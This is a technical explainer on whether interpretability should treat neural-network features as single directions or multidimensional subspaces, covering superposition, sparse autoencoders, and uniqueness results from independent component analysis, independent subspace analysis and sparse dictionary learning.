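# Should interpretability units be multidimensional subspaces or single feature directions?

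## Features, directions and subspaces in a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. Researchers analyze the network's *activations*. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. In a language model this vector often has thousands of entries, so each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To interpret it, researchers try to split it into parts that each have their own meaning, and they have to decide beforehand what kind of part to look for. In most work since 2022, they have looked for *directions*. A direction is a fixed vector scaled by a single number, so making an activation "more French" moves it further along one line. Other researchers look for *subspaces*, which are spanned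 by two or more vectors and within which a property can vary in more than one way.

Neither approach uses the individual neuron, a single entry of the vector, as its unit. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, but this may only mean that the properties' directions don't line up with the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with two neurons that stores one property on each. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, but the layer loses no information and the two directions remain at right angles. In much of a language model, no operation favors the neuron axes over any others, so there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with them.

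### Activations as sums of directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to define the term more precisely in *Toy Models of Superposition* but were not sure of any of their definitions. If every function of the input is a feature, then so are arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting features to properties people understand would exclude any that a network has discovered and people have not. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it was slightly circular.

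Their model of how features make up an activation has lasted better:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … = Σ fᵢvᵢ

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the value of that feature on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The values can depend on the text in complicated ways, but the activation is a sum of the feature directions weighted by those values. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to tend to represent features this way because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. A neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if its weights point along the feature's direction.

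A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent far more properties than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. As a result, the features interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. When two neighboring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction returns 1.31, and the extra 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) comes from the neighbor. Such errors stay tolerable while few features are active at once. They can also be much smaller in a large space, because the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps stay below a chosen limit grows exponentially with the dimension.

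Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. It is less certain that large language models do the same. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to unrelated properties for other reasons and the usual tools can return interpretable features even where no superposition exists.

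### Activations as sums of subspaces

Now take the days of the week. They have an order, and the order closes on itself: Sunday is as near to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A network could ignore this and give each day a direction of its own, seven in all. It could also place the days around a circle in a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, and proposed a more general sum to accommodate them:

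x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + … = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, and each Vᵢ is a matrix with one column per number. For an idealized weekday feature, V has two columns, u and w, which span the plane, and day k (counting Monday as 0) has the coordinates cos(360°·k/7) and sin(360°·k/7). The feature adds cos(360°·k/7)·u + sin(360°·k/7)·w to the activation. Superposition carries over, except that Engels and colleagues require nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of nearly orthogonal directions. Any unit vector from one subspace must have at most a small inner product with any unit vector from another.

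Written this way, the weekday feature is also a sum of two one-dimensional terms, one along u and one along w. Every activation that fits the second model therefore fits the first as well, which is why Engels and colleagues present theirs as a stricter version of the older hypothesis. Algebra alone cannot settle the choice between the two models, but the way the coordinates behave can be evidence for a subspace. The two weekday coordinates never vary independently, because their squares always add up to one. The axes u and w are also arbitrary, because rotating both by the same angle within the plane and adjusting the coordinates to match leaves the activation unchanged.

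Instead treating each of the seven days as its own direction fits the first model poorly, because that model requires nearly orthogonal directions and the days on the circle are far from orthogonal. Neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.62, and days three steps apart point in almost opposite directions, with an inner product of −0.90.

Engels and colleagues reserve the second model for *irreducible* features, meaning those that no rotation and shift of the coordinates can split into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. (Independent subspace analysis, an older statistical method, uses the same word for a test of independence alone.) Their example of a reducible feature is dog breed, if the network gives each breed its own axis. In a text about a poodle, only the poodle axis is then nonzero, so separate directions are enough to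 describe the feature.

"Dimension" has two senses here. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, since a single angle locates any point on it, but the smallest flat space through the origin that contains it is a plane. When researchers call the weekday feature two-dimensional, they mean the plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish the two. In their model, each feature has a *manifold*, a smooth curve or surface inside its own low-dimensional subspace, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of the few manifolds active on that input. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line out from zero, the model reduces to the sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to prove results, and they say they are not claiming that real networks obey it.

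### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

In practice nobody knows the features of a trained network in advance and researchers have to estimate them. Their standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a *dictionary*, a large set of vectors called *atoms*. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

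z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

W and b are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and aⱼ is an atom. Each entry zⱼ together with its atom makes up one *latent*. Training minimizes, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Training usually fixes every atom's length at one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms, with no gain in sparsity. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

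The decoder has the same form as the first model, with atoms in place of feature directions, so each latent can only scale one fixed vector. The encoder is built on the same assumption, since it computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation. The penalty applies to each latent separately. A weekday that needs two coordinates takes two latents, and no term in the objective groups them.

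An SAE can still reconstruct the weekday circle, because several atoms can span the plane the circle lies in. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the geometry of the activations somewhere in its latents. It is unclear whether someone who examined the latents one at a time would notice that geometry.

### Linear and one-dimensional are different claims

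Elhage and colleagues defined a representation as linear if its features correspond to directions. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah called this definition confusing because it combines two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions, and a more intense feature contributes the same vector scaled up.

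A circle of weekdays can satisfy the second claim while violating the first. Each day corresponds to a ray from the center. A stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along Tuesday's ray, different days lie at different angles, and the whole contribution adds to those of other features. Olah thought the second claim, the mathematical one, was much deeper. If it failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions such as how to read a network's weights, whereas most existing methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) trained to detect Tuesday still finds a direction, Tuesday's ray, though there are infinitely many such rays and none is privileged.

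He also suggested that continuity would favor the multidimensional reading, meaning that the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. He warned that a clean circle along the two axes of greatest variation may be only part of the feature, because a network may bend a curve into extra dimensions to push neighboring values apart.

Engels and colleagues, whose work prompted the note, agree with it in a footnote. Their features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The confusion has persisted, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the weekday circles as counterexamples to linearity. The circles do contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, which the survey defines as the claim that all features are linear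 directions, but they are compatible with addition and scaling. The survey also includes a stronger counterexample from Csordás and colleagues, who found that some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, so that scaling a vector changes which position it represents.

Features can be one-dimensional and add up properly without being linearly readable. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h for the first feature and the negative part for the second is wrong only when both are on, which is very rare if each is rare. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) compare the widths that linear and nonlinear decoders need in general.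 If at most k of m features are active at once, a width on the order of k·log(m/k) suffices for a nonlinear decoder, while linear readout needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k. Olah considered making readability part of the definition of a linear representation but left the question open.

### Three meanings of "the right unit"

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary atoms and parts of circuits among the things interpretability researchers call features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions.

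A statistician may want an *identifiable* unit, meaning one that the data determine uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Someone reverse-engineering the network wants the unit it computes with, the one later layers read and transform. An auditor with ten thousand latents to review wants units that people can label quickly and correctly. Shi and colleagues separate the first two goals on a scale of claims about features, where recovering a direction from activations is a different achievement from showing that the network's behavior depends on it. They add that a feature that is easy to describe in words is not necessarily one that the network uses.

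The best unit for the weekday circle can depend on whether the criterion is what the activations determine, what the network uses or what people can easily label. The activations may determine the plane but not the axes within it, in which case the identifiable unit is the plane. The unit the network uses depends on the task. It could find the day three days after Friday by rotating the whole circle, which takes both coordinates, but to tell weekends from working days it would need only one direction in the plane, with Saturday and Sunday at one end. People will probably find a latent that fires on Tuesdays easier to label than a plane, which they have to plot to understand.

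Researchers have found a direction that steers language models toward or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not make the direction the only or the complete representation of refusal; a manifold that nobody has looked for might also matter. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that subspaces are the better building blocks for circuits because they often match whole variables. This argument is about computation, so it would hold even if people found directions easier to interpret. The paper also reports small subspaces with no clear interpretation.

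*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a wrong choice of unit can undermine any work that relies on it. A researcher who sees one latent activate for Tuesday may mistake a short stretch of a curve representing the days of the week for a separate detector. Steering by increasing that latent alone can then push the activation off the curve, into a region that the network's activations rarely occupy. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations gradually from the center of the Wednesday examples to the center of the Thursday ones, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

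## When independent subspaces can be recovered uniquely

Long before anyone asked the question about neural networks, researchers in signal processing studied which units a set of measurements determines. Their standard example is a crowded party where several microphones each record a different weighted sum of the voices. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights.

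### Single directions

Write x for the n recordings at one moment and s for the n voices, or *sources*. In the simplest model,

x = As

where the *mixing matrix* A is a fixed but unknown n × n matrix that has an inverse. If a₁, a₂, … are its columns, this is the same as x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, a sum of directions with exactly as many features as dimensions. (Superposition breaks that condition, and the next section deals with it.) *Independent component analysis*, or ICA, adds the assumption that the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing some of them gives no information about the others.

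Sources and their columns can be recovered only up to scale and order, because doubling a source and halving its column leaves x unchanged, as does reordering the sources together with their columns. Comon proved in 1994 that these are the only ambiguities if at most one source is Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives this from an older theorem about two descriptions of the same data, x = As and x = A′s′, each with independent, non-constant sources. Every column of A′ is then either a multiple of some column of A or the direction of a Gaussian source. If no source is Gaussian, the two matrices have the same columns up to order and scale. If exactly one is Gaussian, a short extra argument matches the remaining column.

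The theorem does not hold for two Gaussian sources. If they are independent and have variance one, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of them is a round cloud with no edges or corners to identify the original axes. Rotating the axes by any angle gives new coordinates that are also independent Gaussians. For every rotation matrix Q, the sources Qs with the mixing matrix AQᵀ therefore give exactly the same distribution of x as s with A. Two independent uniform sources instead fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because a point with an extreme value on one of the new axes must lie near a corner of the square, where the other coordinate is close to zero.

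Kurtosis makes the difference concrete. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, the excess kurtosis is E[s⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If every source has variance one and w is a vector of length one, then

kurt(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) = w₁⁴·kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴·kurt(s₂) + …

An equal mixture of two uniform sources has w₁⁴ = w₂⁴ = 1/4, so its excess kurtosis is −0.6, halfway between the values for a uniform source (−1.2) and a Gaussian (0). An algorithm can find the sources by looking for the directions in which excess kurtosis is farthest from zero. If both sources are Gaussian, it is zero in every direction, so this method can't identify them. Comon's theorem requires only that the sources be non-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than nonzero excess kurtosis. Forré's example is a variable that equals a or −a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise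 zero. Its excess kurtosis is zero, but the theorem still covers it because it isn't Gaussian.

### From directions to blocks

Now suppose the guests at the party hold separate conversations in groups. Voices within a group depend on one another because people answer each other, but the groups are independent. Cardoso proposed a model for such data in 1998 and called it multidimensional ICA. Most later authors call it *independent subspace analysis*, or ISA. Each source is now a short vector, and it enters x through a block of columns of A instead of a single column. This is the sum of subspaces from the previous section, with the added assumption that the features are independent.

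Cardoso did not prove that the blocks are unique. Theis proved this in 2004 for k-ISA, the case in which all blocks have the same known size k, under some mild further conditions. Theis (2006) pointed out in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* that uniqueness is no longer guaranteed when the data do not consist of groups of size k. An algorithm will still return groups that are as independent as it can make them, but different algorithms may return different groups. This is a serious limitation for activations, since nobody knows in advance whether a feature needs one dimension or five. Other authors avoided fixed sizes by assuming a particular form of dependence inside each block, such as a tree, but this assumption is also hard to justify for an unfamiliar network.

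Leaving the sizes completely free doesn't work either. Two independent blocks merged into one are still independent of all the others, and the whole vector x, taken as a single block, satisfies the model trivially. Theis's solution was to require the smallest possible blocks. He called a random vector y an *independent component* of x if some invertible linear map turns x into a pair (y, z) in which y and z are independent. A random vector is *irreducible* if it has no independent component of lower dimension than itself. An ISA of x is then an invertible matrix W for which

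Wx = (s₁, s₂, …, s_M)

where the groups sᵢ are irreducible and independent. (The paper's definition asks for pairwise independence, but the result needs each group to be independent of all the others taken together.)

Theis's first theorem is that any x with a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component has an ISA, which is unique except for reordering groups of equal dimension and applying an invertible linear map within a group. Existence is easy to prove, because one can keep splitting x into independent parts until none splits further. The distribution of x also determines the subspaces, since reordering only relabels them and an invertible map within a group changes that group's columns of A but not the subspace they span.

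The second theorem removes the condition on Gaussians by collecting all the Gaussian sources into a single subspace. In a separate result, Theis and Kawanabe showed that x has only one division into a Gaussian part and an independent non-Gaussian part of the lowest possible dimension, up to invertible maps inside each. Applying the first theorem to the non-Gaussian part shows that, for any x with finite covariance, the ISA is unique up to reordering, invertible maps inside each block, and invertible maps inside the pooled Gaussian part. Gaussian sources therefore don't prevent the recovery of the others, though they can't be separated from one another.

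Even Gaussian blocks can become identifiable if there are several related datasets, such as recordings of one scene by different devices. Lahat and Jutten (2019), in *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, studied this case with independent samples, where no single dataset determines its blocks. They proved that the statistical links between the datasets usually determine the blocks, with exceptions arising only from pairs of blocks with the same dimension. Irreducibility is central to their proof too.

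### Why the decomposition is unique

Theis only sketched his proof. Take two decompositions of the same x. It is enough to show that any irreducible independent component y from the second is the same, up to an invertible map, as one of the groups in the first. Sorting the groups by size reduces this to a problem with two groups, s₁ of the same dimension as y and s₂ of a lower dimension. Because every step is linear,

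y = Bs₁ + Cs₂

for some matrices B and C. Linear algebra and the irreducibility of y show that B, which is square, has an inverse.

The harder step is to show that C is zero. Theis did this with the characteristic function of a random vector, which is the average of exp(i t·x) as a function of t. This function determines the distribution, and the joint characteristic function of independent vectors is the product of their separate ones. Since s₁ is independent of s₂, and y is independent of the remainder of x, the same characteristic function factors in two ways. Comparing the factorizations shows that C = 0, so y = Bs₁, which is s₁ in other coordinates.

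In *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (2007), Gutch and Theis described general uniqueness as an open question and sketched a proof with irreducibility as the key condition and no limits on group sizes. They also illustrated the result on a toy example and considered how to extract one subspace without decomposing everything else. In *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012), they proved uniqueness for random vectors with finite covariance and built an algorithm from the proof. They emphasized that the subspace dimensions are also unique, so it makes sense to estimate them from data. They saw this as an advantage over principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance but does not determine how many belong together.

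So this theory doesn't require choosing between directions and subspaces beforehand. If the features are independent, non-Gaussian and one-dimensional, every irreducible block is a line and ISA gives the same answer as ICA. If one feature is a circle instead, its block is a plane. But the theory does require features to be independent, and those in a language model may well not be. For example, a text in French is more likely than others to mention Paris. Two features that depend on each other in this way can end up in one block even if the network stores and uses them separately.

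### A circle and a line

An example shows what the theorem determines and what it does not. Let θ be a uniformly distributed angle, and set s₁ = √2·cos θ and s₂ = √2·sin θ, so that both have variance one. Let s₃ be uniform between −√3 and √3 and independent of θ. The points (s₁, s₂, s₃) then lie on the surface of a tube. A mixing matrix A can squash and tilt the tube, but its ends stay parallel to the plane spanned by a₁ and a₂, and its side runs along a₃.

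The circle is irreducible because no linear change of coordinates can make its two coordinates independent. Independent variables can take every combination of their separate values, but on a circle, or on any ellipse that a linear map makes of it, a point with the largest possible first coordinate has only one possible second coordinate. The circle's coordinates are still uncorrelated, and their dependence appears only in higher moments. When both are scaled to unit variance, the average of s₁²s₂² is 1/2, whereas independence would make it 1.

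By Theis's theorem, the distribution of x determines the plane and the line. One way to find them from data is to measure the excess kurtosis in each direction, which is −1.5 for every direction within the plane and −1.2 along the line. Tilting a direction slightly away from either one brings the kurtosis closer to zero, and midway between them it is (−1.5 − 1.2)/4 = −0.675. The kurtosis is therefore lowest on a whole ring of directions in the plane and has an isolated local minimum along the line.

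As with the weekday circle, no pair of axes in the plane is special, because adding a constant angle to θ rotates s₁ and s₂ without changing their distribution. If A stretches the circle into an ellipse, the ellipse's longest and shortest diameters depend on A, and they disappear once the data are *whitened*, meaning linearly transformed so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. A pair of Gaussian sources has no special axes either, but in that case it is because the coordinates are independent in every whitened basis, whereas the circle's coordinates are not independent in any of them.

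### Finding the blocks

Theis tested three ordinary ICA algorithms on mixtures of sources made up of one two-dimensional and one one-dimensional irreducible component, running each algorithm 100 times. None recovered the original mixing matrix, as expected when the axes inside the plane are arbitrary. Two of the algorithms, JADE and Extended Infomax, did recover the subspaces. Two of their three directions spanned the correct plane and the third gave the line, so the only missing information was which two directions belonged together. Theis did not report the same for FastICA, the third algorithm.

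Matrix algebra explains JADE's success. After whitening, only an orthogonal matrix E remains unknown. JADE computes a set of matrices M₁, M₂, … from fourth-order cumulants, statistics that measure dependence beyond correlation. Cumulants that involve two independent groups are zero, so in coordinates that separate the groups, all the matrices have nonzero entries only in blocks along the diagonal, one block per group. *Joint block diagonalization* is the search for a single E that gives every EᵀMₖE this form. JADE looks for coordinates in which the matrices are as close as possible to fully diagonal, which amounts to assuming blocks of size one.

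Theis proved that the two searches are compatible. A block-diagonal solution that is also as diagonal as possible within each block is a local minimum of JADE's objective function, though JADE may have other minima too. One can therefore run JADE first, average the resulting matrices, set small entries to zero, and permute rows and columns until the remaining entries form blocks. The block sizes don't have to be specified in advance because the procedure finds them.

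To test this, Theis generated 100 symmetric matrices of size 40 × 40, with ten blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. He mixed them with a random orthogonal matrix and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, so the signal was about three times as strong as the noise. The algorithm found all ten block sizes, and its estimate of the mixing matrix was correct up to the permitted changes. This tested only the matrix step, because the matrices were constructed with the block structure rather than computed from samples of a mixed signal.

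The block sizes were less reliable when estimated from samples. In ten dimensions, with 10,000 samples and true sizes of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the algorithm split one of the planes into two lines. Theis got the correct subspaces by rejoining the lines, but he had to know the answer to do so, and he found the result quite sensitive to the threshold for small entries. In another test, with 100,000 samples of two Gaussians, a uniform source and a two-dimensional source, recovery was nearly perfect in 99 of 100 runs. The guarantee that the dimensions are unique applies to the exact distribution. With finite data, someone has to decide how small a dependence counts as none, and changing that cutoff can split a plane into two lines or merge two lines into a plane.

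### When ICA followed by grouping is enough

Other researchers had also found in experiments that algorithms designed for ISA were often no better, and sometimes worse, than plain ICA followed by a search for the right grouping. In *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006) proved that this two-step method is justified under a certain condition.

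Their argument uses entropy, written H, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. On whitened data, ICA can look for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the entropies of the individual coordinates, while ISA minimizes the sum of the joint entropies of the blocks. Let u₁, …, u_d be the coordinates of one multidimensional source. The condition is that

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

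for every vector w of length one. In words, no blend of the coordinates may have less entropy than the weighted average of their own entropies. Independent variables always satisfy this inequality, so blending coordinates from different sources is never an advantage. The condition demands the same of coordinates from one source.

The proof applies the inequality twice to each output of a candidate solution, which is a weighted sum of the true sources' coordinates. The first application splits the output into contributions from different sources, and the second splits each contribution into coordinates. Together they give a lower bound on the output's entropy. Because the matrix is orthogonal, the squared weights on each true coordinate sum to one across all outputs, so the outputs' total entropy is at least the sum of the true coordinates' entropies. The true coordinates are therefore among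 the minimizers of the ICA cost, and the only step left is to sort them into blocks.

Szabó and colleagues listed several kinds of source that meet the condition:

- Spherical sources, whose distribution is the same after any rotation, and elliptical ones, which are linearly stretched versions of them. For a spherical source all projections have the same entropy and the inequality becomes an equality.
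- Two-dimensional sources whose density is unchanged by a quarter turn.
- Two-dimensional sources whose coordinates depend on each other only weakly, in a sense that Takano made precise.

It is enough for some rotated version of the coordinates to satisfy the inequality, since ISA leaves rotations inside a block open anyway. The circle from the example belongs to the first kind. ICA has no preferred axes to find in its plane, so it should return two arbitrary ones, and the grouping step can then put them back together. (For the joint entropy to be finite the circle needs a little thickness.)

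A companion report, *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz), extends the theorem to complex-valued sources. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) uses the theorem to group ICA outputs without knowing the block dimensions or trying every possible grouping.

The theorem is encouraging for researchers who already have methods for finding directions, because it gives conditions under which directions are a sound first step towards subspaces. But it covers ICA, not sparse autoencoders, which minimize a different objective. Its inequality is also hard to verify, because it concerns sources that haven't been recovered yet. And the theorem guarantees only that the true coordinates are among the minimizers, so an algorithm can still stop at a different solution.

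### Axes inside an irreducible block

An irreducible block has no independent parts, but this doesn't mean that it has no natural axes. Consider two sources that share a random scale, like two speakers whose microphones someone keeps turning up and down together:

s₁ = σε₁, s₂ = σε₂

Here σ is positive, ε₁ and ε₂ have mean zero, and all three are independent. For example, let σ² be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, let ε₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let ε₂ be uniform between −√3 and √3. A plot of s₁ against s₂ shows four vertical bars. The inner two, at s₁ = ±0.71, run from −1.22 to 1.22, and the outer two, at s₁ = ±1.22, run from −2.12 to 2.12. The two coordinates are dependent, since s₁ determines the length of the bar, but the axes are still visible in the plot as the directions along and across the bars.

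Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, give a theorem that justifies those axes. They replace independence with a weaker property. One variable is *mean independent* of another if knowing the second doesn't change the expected value of the first, although it may change the spread. Sources are *pairwise mean independent* if this holds for every pair in both directions. Sources with a shared scale always qualify, because each εᵢ averages to zero whatever value the other source takes. They prove that x = As still determines A up to order and scale if the sources are pairwise mean independent and, in a technical sense, sufficiently general. They also prove that if mean independence fails for even one ordered pair of sources, the cumulants of x generally no longer determine A.

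The case with four bars is small enough to check by hand. Let K(α) be the fourth cumulant of the data projected onto a line at angle α to the s₁ axis, which for variance one is the excess kurtosis. Then

K(α) = −1.75·cos⁴α + 1.5·cos²α·sin²α − 0.75·sin⁴α

The outer coefficients are the fourth cumulants of s₁ and s₂, and the middle one comes from their shared scale. If two perpendicular axes give mean-independent coordinates, K must have zero slope at both. Here K has zero slope at 0, 90 and about ±52 degrees. The axes at 0 and 90 degrees are the only perpendicular pair among these, so only they qualify.

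Ribot and colleagues show that, in general, the axes are unique at fourth order exactly when the sources all have different fourth cumulants. Here the cumulants are −1.75 and −0.75, so the axes are unique. The same result proves that the block is irreducible, meaning that no linear change of coordinates gives two independent coordinates. Independent coordinates are also mean independent, so they would have to lie along these same axes, where the sources are dependent. ISA therefore groups the two sources into a single plane, even though the data determine the axes inside it.

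The condition on the fourth cumulants matters because mean independence alone may not determine the axes. For example, a uniform distribution on a square has mean-independent coordinates along both its sides and its diagonals. Full independence would identify the sides, because only they give independent coordinates. The same ambiguity arises for two sources with a shared scale whenever ε₁ and ε₂ follow the same symmetric distribution. The sum and difference of the sources are then also mean independent, and higher cumulants don't resolve the ambiguity. For skewed sources, third cumulants determine the axes if at most one of these cumulants is zero, but for symmetric sources they are all zero.

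In practice, Ribot and colleagues find the axes by whitening the data, estimating the fourth-order cumulants, and searching for the rotation that brings the cumulants of the form κ(sᵢ, sⱼ, sⱼ, sⱼ) closest to zero. In their simulations, the weaker assumption gave more stable estimates than full independence, which could make the estimates worse.

Mean independence doesn't justify splitting every block that people would want to divide. The dog breeds from the previous section each have their own axis, and Engels and colleagues' definition splits them. But they also form one irreducible block under ISA, because the presence of one breed rules out the others. The breeds are not mean independent either, since a text about a poodle lowers the expected value on the beagle axis to zero. Justifying separate directions for the breeds requires a different assumption, such as sparsity.

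No assumption of this kind can single out a pair of axes for the uniform circle, because its distribution is the same after any rotation. Its coordinates are mean independent along every pair of perpendicular axes, K is −1.5 at every angle, and no other statistic can distinguish the axes either. The theorem's requirement of sufficiently general sources excludes the uniform circle because of this symmetry.

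Seven equally frequent weekdays, evenly spaced around a circle, come close to this case. Their moments match those of the full circle up to the sixth order, so a method based on third or fourth cumulants cannot fix the axes. Seventh-order moments can distinguish the days from the gaps between them, but they single out seven equivalent directions instead of two axes. If some days were more frequent than others, the symmetry would break, but any axes a method then found would reflect how often the text mentions each day, and not necessarily how the network uses them.

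## When sparsity fixes directions or subspaces uniquely

Theis's theorem on independent subspaces requires an invertible mixing matrix A, which superposition rules out. If a layer with 4,000 dimensions stores 100,000 one-dimensional features, A has 4,000 rows and 100,000 columns, and infinitely many lists of feature values produce the same activation. Choosing among them requires a further assumption. Dictionary learning assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input.

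### Independence with more sources than dimensions

Independence alone still determines something. Take three independent, non-Gaussian sources in a plane, with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃

Statisticians call this case *overcomplete ICA*. The older theorem from which Forré derives Comon's result, published by Kagan, Linnik and Rao in 1973, does not need an invertible matrix. If no two columns of A are proportional and no source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines all the columns up to order and scale, even when there are more columns than dimensions. The reason is that the logarithm of the characteristic function of x splits into one term per source:

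log φ(t) = ψ₁(a₁·t) + ψ₂(a₂·t) + ψ₃(a₃·t)

Each term in the sum varies along only one direction. If another set of directions gave the same sum, any term whose direction is missing from that set would have to cancel against terms that vary along other directions, and only polynomials can do that. A non-constant source whose log characteristic function is a polynomial must be Gaussian.

Knowing all three directions exactly may not be enough to recover the values of the sources on a given input. In the example, a₂ = a₁ + a₃, so adding 1 to s₁ and s₃ and subtracting 1 from s₂ leaves x unchanged. Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, describe a similar problem for noisy data, where a single dataset can determine the mixing matrix but not the sources. By combining several datasets, they also recover the distributions of the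 sources, but only when there are no more sources than dimensions.

For the same three sources, ISA returns the whole plane as a single block, which is irreducible under Theis's definition. According to a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. The three sources are not Gaussian, so x can have two independent coordinates only if each source is missing from at least one of them. But a coordinate in a plane can leave out only one direction, so two coordinates cannot leave out all three. The same argument applies to any larger set of non-Gaussian sources whose directions are in general position, where ISA correctly but uselessly returns the entire activation space as a single block.

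The example also shows why the overcomplete theorem does not directly extend to subspaces. The same x can consist of either one irreducible plane or three independent irreducible lines, so irreducibility no longer guarantees a unique decomposition. A version for subspaces would need a stricter definition of an indivisible block.

### Sparse codes

Sparsity can determine the feature values as well as the directions. Let the *code* of an activation be its list of feature values z, with at most K nonzero entries. The *spark* of a dictionary A is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2K, each activation has only one code. Two different codes z and z′ for the same activation would give A(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries, some set of at most 2K atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark condition.

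The five directions in a plane from the earlier example of superposition have a spark of 3, because any two are independent and any three are not. One active feature is therefore always readable. Two are not, since

a₁ + a₂ = 2.62a₂ + 1.62a₅

and nothing in the activation distinguishes two features of strength 1 from a different pair with larger values. Higher dimensions leave more room. Randomly chosen directions in d dimensions have a spark of d + 1, the maximum, so in principle up to d/2 of them can be active at once.

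Linearly independent atoms can still nearly cancel, so most theorems use a quantitative condition, the *lower restricted isometry property*. It requires a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. A small error in the activation then causes only a proportionate error in the code.

The results above assume that the dictionary is known. Learning it from activations also requires the features to occur in enough different combinations. Several papers since 2006 have proved that the dictionary is unique under such conditions when the number of atoms and the maximum number of active atoms are fixed in advance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) proved a broader result that also compares dictionaries of different sizes.

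They assume that every activation equals Az exactly, where A has M atoms of length one and satisfies the lower isometry condition, and z has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative. They call the code *K-rich* if it passes a test for every set of K atoms. Take the inputs that use no atoms outside the set. Their codes must be too varied to fit into finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions. In effect, every combination of K features has to occur, with values that vary freely. A competing dictionary, which must satisfy the same isometry condition, is *efficient* if at least one of the following holds:

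- It has M atoms and at most K active.
- It has fewer than K active, whatever its size.
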